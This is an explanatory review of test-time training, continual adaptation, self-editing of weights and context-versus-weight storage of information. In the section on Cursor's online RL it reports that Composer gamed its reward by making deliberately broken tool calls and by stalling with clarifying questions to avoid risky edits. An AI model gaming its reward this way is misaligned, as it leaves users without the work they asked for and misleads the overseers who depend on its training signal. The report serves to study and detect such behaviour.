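The name "test-time training" suggests that these models learn from what they read. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, dispute this for layers that train on keys and values. Suppose the inner network turns a key into a hidden vector φ(k) and then multiplies it by a final matrix W. A gradient step adds gφ(k)ᵀ to W, where g is the learning rate times the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. When the model later reads with a query q, this write adds

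g × (φ(k)·φ(q))

to the result. This has the form of linear attention, a value multiplied by a score for how well the key matches the query. In the delta-rule example, the two writes have g = 3 and g = 3.2. A query of (1, 0) matches their keys with scores of 1 and 0.6, and 3 × 1 + 3.2 × 0.6 = 4.92, the same reading as before. Liu and colleagues prove that the form also holds for many steps, for momentum and for inner networks with several layers.

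They also report experiments that seem inconsistent with the idea that the layers memorise values. They retrained a language model with the inner loop reversed, so that each step raised the inner loss. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, fell from 16.43 to 16.19. Using keys in place of queries gave 16.18. Taking more inner steps during use reduced the inner loss but made the model's predictions worse. Simplifying the layer to ordinary linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80. The best version updated just the last layer of the inner network and reached 15.93.

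The reversed-loop result is less surprising than it looks. The models in these experiments used a loss whose gradient step writes vkᵀ. Reversing the step writes −vkᵀ, and the outer loop can compensate by learning to produce −v instead of v. The delta rule's squared-error loss doesn't allow this, because with β = 1 a reversed step would double the error each time the same key came back. The result for extra inner steps is also weak evidence, since the outer loop had trained the model to work with a different number of inner steps.

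The equivalence also uses "linear attention" in a broader sense than usual. In ordinary linear attention, a token's value doesn't depend on what the memory already contains. Under the delta rule, the second write had a value of 3.2 instead of 5 because the memory already returned 1.8. The same calculation is both a gradient step on a regression loss and a form of attention, so the proof doesn't rule out that the layer is learning. But it does show that a layer's gradient steps aren't evidence that it can do something attention can't.

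The proof requires a linear final layer with no bias, and Liu and colleagues exclude TTT-E2E, whose loss is computed at the end of the whole network. But In-Place TTT's update is already a sum of values times keys, so it amounts to adding linear attention to an MLP.

If the system resets the fast weights, the effect of updating them lasts no longer than that of a prompt. The model's answer still comes from p(y | c, x; θ), where θ includes the slow weights and the fast weights' starting values. θ and the text so far determine the fast weights at any point, just as they determine the key-value cache.

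### Use in released models

At least one released model already uses the delta rule. Gated DeltaNet combines the rule with a factor that makes old associations fade, and Tandon and colleagues note that the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested this design at large scale in its open-weight model Kimi Linear.

TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP are still research methods with public code, and the largest model in their published tests has 14 billion weights. Similar research has begun in robotics. RoboTTT, a model from researchers at Nvidia, Stanford University and elsewhere, takes gradient steps on its fast weights as a robot works, so it can draw on 8,000 time steps of video and movement. 刘 (2026) reports in *李飞飞团队联手英伟达，推出全新模型RoboTTT，让机器人读懂上下文* that it completed a five-minute, ten-stage assembly task that every baseline model failed.

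## Updates that accumulate during deployment

Without a reset, each case starts from the weights that the previous one left behind. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, write the update as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(xₜ; θₜ),

where xₜ is the batch of inputs at step t and α is the learning rate.

Gains can now build up. When a car drives into fog, its vision model can use what it learned from the first foggy pictures on the next thousand. But errors can build up too, because without correct answers, the training signal usually comes from the model's own predictions. An update that makes the predictions worse also makes the next training signal worse. The rotation task didn't have this problem, because the system knew the correct angle whatever the model predicted.

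### Tent

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*, trains an image classifier to be more confident. Its loss is the *entropy* of the predicted probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p ln p

For two classes with probabilities (0.6, 0.4), the entropy is 0.67 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.33 nats. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so moving from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) lowers the loss by the same amount whether the first class is right or wrong.

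A step towards confidence also makes the next step larger, at least at first. Suppose the model computes the first probability from a score z as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The gradient of the entropy with respect to z is then −z·p(1 − p), which is −0.097 at p = 0.6. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises p to 0.62, where the gradient is −0.118.

Training for confidence can still help because confident predictions are right more often on average. But a model can reduce the entropy for a single picture to zero by giving its most probable class a probability of 1, even if that class is wrong. Tent makes this harder by adapting to whole batches and changing very few parameters. It works on the normalisation layers, which subtract a batch's mean from each activation, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by a number γ and add a number β. Tent recomputes the means and deviations for each batch and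 takes gradient steps on γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Each gradient step comes after the model has classified the batch, so it affects only later batches.

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur. Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% when they only recomputed the means and deviations. Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% on a larger change, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

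### Collapse over long streams

The usual ImageNet-C test resets the model to its original weights for every kind and severity of corruption, as Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) point out in *RDumb*. They removed the resets and built a much longer test, CCC, with 7.5 million images per run, in which one corruption gradually fades into another while the overall difficulty stays about the same. They call a model *collapsed* when it becomes less accurate than the same model without adaptation.

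The table compares accuracy on a stream of 750,000 images and on the medium difficulty of CCC:

| Method | Protection against collapse | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Not needed | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| New means and deviations only | No gradient steps | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | None beyond its basic design | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| CoTTA | Averaged teacher, small random resets | 34.0% | 7.7% |
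| ETA | Filtering | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | Filtering and anchoring | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | Filtering and a full reset every 1,000 steps | 46.5% | 38.9% |

*Filtering* skips images if the model is unsure about them or its predictions resemble earlier ones. *Anchoring* adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their original values. ETA, which only filters, did very well on the shorter stream of 750,000 images but was almost useless on the longer one, so the shorter test was not long enough to reveal the problem. Adding either anchoring (EATA) or resets (RDumb) to the same filter prevented the collapse, but anchoring was less dependable. With a vision transformer, a different kind of network, EATA scored 38.5% on the long stream, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb scored 50.2%.

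Periodic resets sacrifice little accuracy because the model adapts again quickly. On corruptions that Press and colleagues had set aside for choosing settings, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The exact interval mattered little once it was long enough. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions drift too far, which raised accuracy by 2–3 points over fixed intervals.

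An operator would need to detect that drift early. Press and colleagues found that Tent-style training makes the weights keep growing, but the sharp growth came only after accuracy had collapsed.

CoTTA's averaged *teacher* is another common protection. The model that adapts, the *student*, learns to match the predictions of a second copy whose weights follow the student's slowly:

teacher ← β × teacher + (1 − β) × student

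With the usual β of 0.999, the original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The student's errors gradually enter the teacher, which then passes them back as training targets.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested CoTTA's training loss without its other protections. The student's accuracy averaged 27.3% over one pass through ImageNet-C but only 7.9% over 20 passes, below the unadapted model's 18.0%. When they froze the teacher at its original weights, the student averaged 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20.

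Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can learn. With the full CoTTA method and batches of 64 pictures, a moving teacher scored 52.8% over the 20 passes and a frozen one 35.4%. But with batches of 10, the moving teacher scored 3.8% and the frozen one 27.6%. The moving teacher is better when its settings suit the stream, but an operator without labels can't easily check whether they do.

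Resets aren't always the best choice either. In the same study, EATA scored slightly higher than RDumb (43.3% to 41.7%) on the repeated ImageNet-C stream with batches of 64. RDumb scored higher (81.1% to 61.6%) on CIFAR-10-C, a repeated stream of smaller images.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model can also lose old abilities even when every training signal is correct, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because many tasks share the same weights, and a gradient step computed only from one task's loss can make the model worse at the others. The same thing happened on a small scale in the delta-rule memory, where storing a second correct value corrupted the first.

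The standard remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Maharana and colleagues explain that test-time methods usually can't use replay, because these methods assume the operator has no access to the original training data. A deployed model may then lose the general abilities that its developer checked before release.

Sójka and colleagues measured this loss by counting *negative flips*, pictures that the original model classified correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. The share of negative flips rose over time in most of their experiments with moving teachers, and it stayed level when the teachers were frozen. The count can't separate forgetting from accumulated errors, since both can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

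### Language models that train on majority votes

For a language model, agreement among several answers can replace low entropy as the training signal. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers the same question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that give this answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The system then updates the weights to make rewarded answers more likely.

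Suppose ten attempts give "12" five times, "15" four times and "9" once. Training on the most common answer makes a correct answer more likely next time if 12 is correct, but if 15 is correct, it reduces the chance of a right answer below the initial 40%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the votes in each round. It proposes verifying answers with external tools, so that a false answer can lose the vote even if it is popular.

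*TTRL* reports that the trained model can become more accurate than the majority votes that supplied its rewards. One likely reason is that a wrong vote can still produce many correct rewards. For example, if the correct answer is 7, ten attempts might give "12" three times, "7" once and six other wrong answers. The vote then wrongly rewards "12" and not "7", but it correctly gives the other six no reward. The votes can also improve as the model does.

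Training on majority-vote labels works less well when the model's mistakes are consistent. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on hard reasoning tasks the majority may share a systematic error, and that voting discards the rest of the distribution. A vote of 51 to 49 produces the same label as a vote of 100 to 0. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several reports of failure and collapse, and notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

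### Training data that the model writes itself

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. When the model receives a new passage, it produces a *self-edit*, which might list the passage's implications and can also specify training settings such as the learning rate. The system fine-tunes the model on the self-edit and keeps the new weights. Beforehand, reinforcement learning teaches the model to write useful self-edits by rewarding those that improve its performance after the update.

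*Self-Adapting Language Models* also tests forgetting. The model received a stream of passages and updated its weights after each one. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated. The reinforcement learning had rewarded the model for learning new material but not for retaining earlier material, so this result doesn't show how well a model trained for retention would do.

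### A model that edits its own weights

Two studies from November 2026 use no gradient steps. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra found a cause in the weights and changed 0.016% of them. The small model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

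Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model do this to itself. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, a report on its answers to 256 practice problems. Many of its answers had run out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. In each turn of the session that followed, the model could take one of three actions:

- run Python code that reads or changes its weights
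- answer practice problems with and without an edit, using the same random seeds for both
- read its own activations on chosen texts.

During the session, the model could run itself up to 20 times and execute code up to 200 times. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, and the weights of the copy conducting the session stayed fixed. Fan and colleagues describe this as improvement without training, although the model still searches for weights that score better on practice problems.

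Before accepting an edit, the software tested it once on 256 reserved problems that the model couldn't access during the session. The model then saw the result and chose whether to submit or withdraw the edit. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits. It withdrew two others after the test showed a gain of only 0.2 points, and three sessions ended without an edit worth testing.

Fan and colleagues then tested the submitted edits on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers to each. The unedited model scored 57.2%:

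| Session | Main change | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A timing parameter in 7 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points, not significant |
| 2 | One direction in the output of layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | The same timing parameter in all 48 linear-attention layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The best edit raised accuracy to 63.8%. According to the model's own explanation, the edit makes the linear-attention layers forget older information faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that hit the limit of 16,384 tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from finishing more answers, and a higher token limit might have recovered some of those answers without any edit.

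The edits didn't build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose over the eight sessions without ever falling, but the acceptance test compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit already in use. Session 2's edit also scored higher than session 8's on that test but lower on the unseen problems. Three edits with different scores would appear in rising order one time in six by chance.

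Smaller models did badly in an earlier version of the experiment, which had no test on reserved problems. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal the damage. Each smaller model had one session of this kind, which is too few to show how reliably the ability improves with size.

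The 27-billion-weight model could also repair deliberate damage to a copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which reduced its accuracy to zero. The undamaged model located the matrix and limited extreme values in it and in 19 others. The repaired copy scored 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Changing only the damaged matrix would have raised the score to 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered accuracy.

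### Cursor's production loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates models from the behaviour of its users. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

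0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

Cursor now uses a similar process for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

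1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. The company runs the new version through a set of evaluations, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

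The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best on answers from the version being trained. Data from an older version shows how users reacted to behaviour that the model may no longer have. The cycle changes the whole model, so it is not parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Niu and colleagues distinguish updates to a running system from signals that a developer saves for separate training. Cursor's loop is closer to separate training, because the model doesn't change between releases. But its updates still accumulate, because each version produces the data that trains the next. Unlike Tent, the loop also tests each update before it reaches users.

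Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time (latency) | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error for these results. The first two measures also resemble the user feedback that the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent measure would be.

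Composer found two ways to exploit its reward. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose to avoid a negative reward. Cursor had deliberately given Tab a similar option, with a reward of zero for showing nothing, but had not intended one for Composer. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

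In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, but the reward gave the model no incentive to return to editing, so the rate of edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

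Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulated test, because users want their work done. With the questions, however, users' reactions didn't correct the behaviour through the reward, and the company had to spot it in a separate statistic, the share of responses that contained an edit.

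## The same information in the context or in the weights: direct comparisons

Results for prompting, test-time training and fine-tuning usually come from separate papers, with different models, data and amounts of computation. A few studies test several methods on the same documents, facts or tasks. Their results sometimes conflict, mostly because they trained on different text or gave the competing method a different amount of computation.

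### Reading a document into the weights

If a document is too long for a model's context, a system could train the model on it piece by piece and then question the updated model. Surya Saka tested this in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* on open models with up to 27 billion weights. The model predicts each chunk of a document from the 2,048 tokens before it. The system records the loss before taking one gradient step on it, and this step changes the last matrix of each MLP in the final quarter of the layers. The system restores the original weights before the next document.

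On books of 32K tokens, the updates lowered the loss by 5–8% in three models with ordinary attention, but by less than 1% in two hybrid models, in which three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet's delta-rule memory. In the models with ordinary attention, the updates lowered the loss far more than a longer context did. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average loss was 3.093 with the 2K window, 3.091 with a 32K context, and 2.922 with the 2K window and updates. The drop from 3.093 to 2.922 means the model gave the correct next token about 19% more probability on average.

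Saka attributes the improvement to vocabulary and style. Each step makes the book's names, spellings and phrasing more likely, which helps predict thousands of later tokens. On this account, the hybrids gain little because their delta-rule memory already makes a similar adjustment as they process the text. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the hybrids are also later releases and their training may have differed in other ways.

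Answering questions about a document is a different test. Saka compared a frozen model that had the whole document, a frozen model that had only the last 2K tokens, and a model that had updated its weights on the whole document but answered with only the last 2K tokens in its context:

| Test | Model | Frozen, whole document | Frozen, last 2K tokens | Updated, last 2K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
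| RULER, 4K tokens | 27B hybrid | 87% | 40% | 38% |
| RULER, 4K tokens | 4B, ordinary attention | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16K tokens | 4B, ordinary attention | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16K tokens (finding facts in a long text) | 27B hybrid | 67% | 23% | 23% |
| Topics of US Supreme Court cases | 27B hybrid | 65% | 40% | 40% |

The updates recovered none of the accuracy that the models lost with the shorter context. Each test had 100 questions, so a difference of two points is two answers. The 4B model provides the stronger evidence, because the updates clearly improved its predictions but didn't help it answer the questions. An early run on another benchmark, LongBench-v2, seemed to show a recovery of 5 points on 60 questions, but the recovery fell to 1.3 points when the run covered 149 questions.

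A fact that appears once in a document affects only one gradient step, and that step also has to fit hundreds of other tokens. To answer a question later, the model would need a link from the question's wording to that fact, and making the document's vocabulary more likely doesn't create that link.

The result applies to one simple recipe. For these tests Saka used chunks of 512 tokens, so a 4K-token document produced only about eight gradient steps. The models had not been trained to use such updates. Feng and colleagues did train their models to use them, and found some improvement on RULER. Saka was the sole author, and the whole project took about 19 hours of computing on data-centre chips.

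### Storing facts and rules

Saka also tried to write individual facts into the weights by training on each one 20 times. Afterwards, Qwen3-4B completed the original sentences every time but answered only 50% of rephrased questions correctly, compared with 83% when the fact was in its prompt. The 27B model's recall depended heavily on format. It answered 78% of rephrased questions correctly in the plain question-and-answer layout used for training, but only 30% when the same questions were in the usual chat format. With the facts in the prompt, it answered 80% correctly in the chat format.

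The training also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. After Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of the drop came from answers that lacked the marker required by the scoring program. But the score also fell under more lenient scoring, from 86% to 72%, so the model's reasoning had suffered too.

Context distillation worked much better for storing a rule. Qwen3-8B judged whether sets of three whole numbers fitted a hidden rule. Saka scored it by the probability that it would rank a random set that fits above a random set that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. Training on a sentence that stated the rule left it at 0.50, even though it could then recite the sentence perfectly. Saka then distilled the prompted model's judgements into a LoRA adapter, and with this adapter and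 no rule in the prompt, the model scored 0.83.

Distilling a rule also left the GSM8K score almost unchanged. Saka concludes that the training objective determines the damage, but the comparison is uneven because it is between one rule in an 8B model and 30 facts in a 4B model.

A model can retain facts in its weights if the training data is richer. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, used distillation to store whole documents in Qwen3-8B. A larger model wrote 20 training questions for each chunk of a document.

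They also tested two methods that store a document as a shorter set of keys and values. A *Cartridge* is a trained set. *Compaction* calculates one that reproduces the attention the full document would receive. The table gives scores when the system already knows which document contains the answer:

| Method | Average of five tests | Calculations from financial reports | Technical support |
|---|---|---|---|
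| Question only | 24.9 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Document in the prompt | 73.6 | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Compaction, half size | 73.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Cartridge, half size | 70.6 | 62.7 | 75.8 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 64.5 | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 |

LoRA achieved 81% of the average gain from putting the document in the prompt. It nearly matched the prompt on technical support but scored 18 points lower on financial calculations, which require exact figures. Saka's models had trained on bare statements with the next-token loss, while this study's models trained on answers to many questions about each passage. That difference probably explains most of the disagreement over whether weights can hold facts.

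The best storage method depends on how much space is available. On patient records, Compaction scored higher than Cartridges at half size (87.7 versus 81.1) but much lower at a hundredth of the size (46.5 versus 77.3).

Adapters become much less useful when the system has to search for the right document. A search usually returns several candidates, and a prompt can include them all. Rakotonirina and colleagues combined several adapters by averaging them. An average of three adapters contains only a third of each one's change, and two of the three may concern irrelevant documents. On technical support, LoRA's score fell from 57.4 with one retrieved document to 23.5 with three. The cache can hold several Cartridges side by side, and their score on patient records rose from 70.8 with one document to 83.2 with ten.

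### Drawing conclusions from new information

A model may be able to repeat a fact but not use it in a new way. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same statements either in its context or as training data. One dataset described fictional celebrities. It might state that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and the test would then ask the model to choose from four names who directed "A Journey Through Time". The model was almost always right with the statements in its context, but after fine-tuning on them it was almost always wrong, scoring far below the 25% expected from guessing.

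The direction of next-token training helps explain this. A sentence that starts with the name teaches the model to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model chose those names regardless of the question. When the sentence is in its context, the model can use the film's title to find the sentence and copy the name.

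Fine-tuning did better when the facts formed a connected whole. In a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of real ones, the fine-tuned model correctly reversed relations more often than chance. Related facts may give the model another way to infer the reversal. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" might connect eagles to birds through the wings. In-context learning still did better overall, but it helped little with categories that had only one fact in the training data. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, also did worse on some tests with the data in its context than after fine-tuning.

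Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve the training data. A model with the original statements in its context wrote rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that combined several documents. Fine-tuning on the expanded data nearly matched in-context learning on the celebrities and often beat it on the categories. The new sentences stated conclusions that the model had failed to draw after training on the originals, though they contained no outside information. The developer runs this extra reasoning once, before deployment.

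The experiments used one family of models and many invented words. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the models were considerably less accurate when given the statements in context. Context may therefore have a larger advantage for ordinary text than for the invented words in most of these tests.

### Test-time training or longer reasoning

A model may miss the relevant passage in a document even when the document fits in the context. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to use extra computation to address this: letting the model reason for longer, or training it briefly on the document.

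The qTTT method reads the whole document once and saves its keys and values. It then takes 32 gradient steps, each on a random passage of 128 tokens, and changes only the matrices that produce queries. It reuses the saved keys and values, so it doesn't have to read the document again after every step.

The method targets the dilution of attention in long texts, which may also have lowered accuracy in the Banking77 test. If all the other tokens in a text of T tokens have equal scores, the relevant token's score must be ln(T − 1) higher to get half of a head's attention. That difference is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. A model that reasons for longer still uses the same query matrices, so it can keep missing the same passage. Changing those matrices can increase the difference between the relevant token's score and the others.

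Bansal and colleagues prove that a gradient step increases it, but the proof assumes a loss that rewards attention to the relevant token. In practice, qTTT has no information about which token is relevant and trains on predicting random passages. The case for qTTT therefore depends on the experiments.

On LongBench-v2, Qwen3-4B averaged 27.0% when it answered directly, 33.5% with up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning and 39.6% with qTTT. On ZeroScrolls, another set of long-document tests, its scores were 18.4, 23.9 and 32.5. The paper's abstract reports qTTT's gains over direct answers, which were 12.6 and 14.1 points. Its gains over longer reasoning were 6.1 and 8.6 points.

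Which method did better depended on the length of the text. When the model had to find an error in a bank log of 512 tokens, longer reasoning scored 36.0% and qTTT 28.0%. With 9,560 tokens, longer reasoning scored 1.0% and qTTT 8.4%. On most summarisation tests, where finding one passage is less of a problem, qTTT had little or no advantage in the larger models.

The two methods may not have used equal amounts of computation. Bansal and colleagues chose 8,192 reasoning tokens using a rule of thumb, which multiplies twice the number of steps by the length of each passage. But by their own measurements, the same 32 steps are equivalent to only 1,365 tokens for an 8K context and 85 for a 128K context. If those measurements are correct, longer reasoning performed worse than qTTT despite using more computation.

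A later study, *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller and less reliable benefit from qTTT on a version of Qwen3-4B trained specifically for reasoning. On LongBench-v2, qTTT lowered accuracy from 46.7% to 44.7% for texts shorter than 64K tokens, but raised it from 30.7% to 34.0% for texts of 64K to 128K tokens.

One difference is that Zhu and colleagues let every version of this model write up to 32,768 tokens, so qTTT had to improve on a model that already reasoned at length. Bansal and colleagues had mostly used qTTT in place of long reasoning.

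The choice of training text is another weakness of the method. Thirty-two passages of 128 tokens cover about 4% of a 100,000-token document, so random passages will often miss the relevant part. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues trained on the same total of 4,096 tokens, split into a few longer passages. Random passages lowered accuracy from 40.4% to 38.9%, while passages selected by GPT-5.5, which had been given the correct answer, raised it to 45.9%.

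A real system doesn't have the correct answer, so Zhu and colleagues had the model choose the passages itself. Training on these passages raised its accuracy to 47.7% on the shorter texts and 35.3% on the longer ones. The study did not test a prompt that repeats the chosen passages after the full document, which might have worked as well as training on them.

### Prompt optimisation or reinforcement learning

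The same question arises when a developer has a set of practice tasks instead of a document. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared GEPA, a prompt optimiser, with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GEPA runs the current prompt on a few tasks, then has a language model read the transcripts, scores and error messages and rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to a pool. It chooses the next prompt to rewrite from those that score best on at least one validation task, even if their average is lower, to keep ideas that are useful in unusual cases.

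GRPO trained a LoRA adapter and made 24,000 attempts on each task. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
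| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six tasks with about a sixth as many attempts on average. The paper's figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. GEPA used most of its attempts to check prompts on the validation set. The attempt counts exclude calls to the model that rewrites the prompt.

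GRPO and GEPA used the same training tasks but different feedback. GRPO used a single score for each attempt, while GEPA also used text describing what had gone wrong. On HotpotQA, for example, the second search should look for whatever the first one missed. A prompt can state this in a sentence, but with reinforcement learning the model has to learn it from scores. The results therefore don't show that it is better to store lessons in text than in weights. Agrawal and colleagues also tried GRPO with full fine-tuning and got a similar result, so the adapter's low rank probably doesn't explain why GRPO did worse.

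Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Learning, Fast and Slow* that, with longer training, updating weights typically produces gains that better prompts alone can't match. They ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps, or until it stopped improving. Agrawal was one of the lead researchers on both studies, so their different conclusions don't come from rivals defending their own methods.

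Tiwari and colleagues got the best results by combining prompt optimization with reinforcement learning. Their system alternates between improving a set of prompts with GEPA and taking six reinforcement learning steps with those prompts. On two tasks, predicting the output of code and a hard version of HoVer, it reached the best score of reinforcement learning alone in a third as many steps. On mathematics, it needed 1.4 times fewer steps. These counts exclude the attempts GEPA makes between steps. They estimate from fitted curves that accuracy on the code task would level off at 47.4% with the combination and 43.0% with reinforcement learning alone.

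### Which content suits which method

Facts are safest in the context, especially if they include exact numbers or if the system has to search several documents for them. A developer who wants to store them in the weights should train on many questions about each fact and on the conclusions that follow from it, because training on the text alone works poorly by comparison.

Style is much easier to store in weights, because the same change helps with almost every token. This is why a few gradient steps on a book improved later predictions without making the model remember its contents. Gröger and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced the changes that a trained LoRA adapter makes for different inputs with the average change. The simplified adapter kept 88% of the original's benefit for traits such as answering in a given language or persona.

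Results for rules depend on whether the model already knows how to follow them. A short rule about whole numbers worked almost equally well in a prompt and in a distilled adapter. In Gröger and colleagues' test, the averaged changes kept 92% of the benefit for familiar operations, such as repeating the last word of the input, but only 74% for arbitrary ciphers and lookup tables, which the model had to learn from the training data.

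Many apparently new skills are also abilities the model already had. Gröger and colleagues trained one vector per layer, which the model adds to its activations whatever the input. Across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks and 18 models, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, while LoRA reached 74.5%. The original model must already have had most of the ability, as with the model whose mathematics improved after training only 13 numbers. In such cases, a good prompt may be enough.

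When the model lacks a skill, training on correct examples has a clearer advantage. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with an invented operation on mathematical formulas. In-context learning did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Saka found a similar limit on CaseHOLD, which tests whether a model can identify the legal principle for which a court decision is cited. Qwen3-8B scored 69.0% without examples and 66.5% with a few in its prompt. Distilling its own prompted answers into its weights gave 65.5%, since those answers were no better than the ones it gave without examples. Training a LoRA adapter on 1,024 correct answers raised the score to 77.5%.

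## Side effects on behaviour that was not meant to change

When Saka trained a LoRA adapter on 1,024 correct answers about court decisions, the model got better at that task. The adapter stays active when the model answers other questions, so it could change answers that have nothing to do with law.

As in the one-weight model, a weight change made for one input also changes the outputs for other inputs, and the training loss usually doesn't measure those outputs. Catastrophic forgetting and the arithmetic errors that followed fact training are side effects on a model's abilities. Training can also change a model's conduct, such as how honestly it answers or whether it accepts human oversight.

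A prompt can also have side effects, but they end once the prompt is gone, because the weights never changed. They can persist if the system saves text that the model wrote under the prompt's influence and includes it in later contexts.

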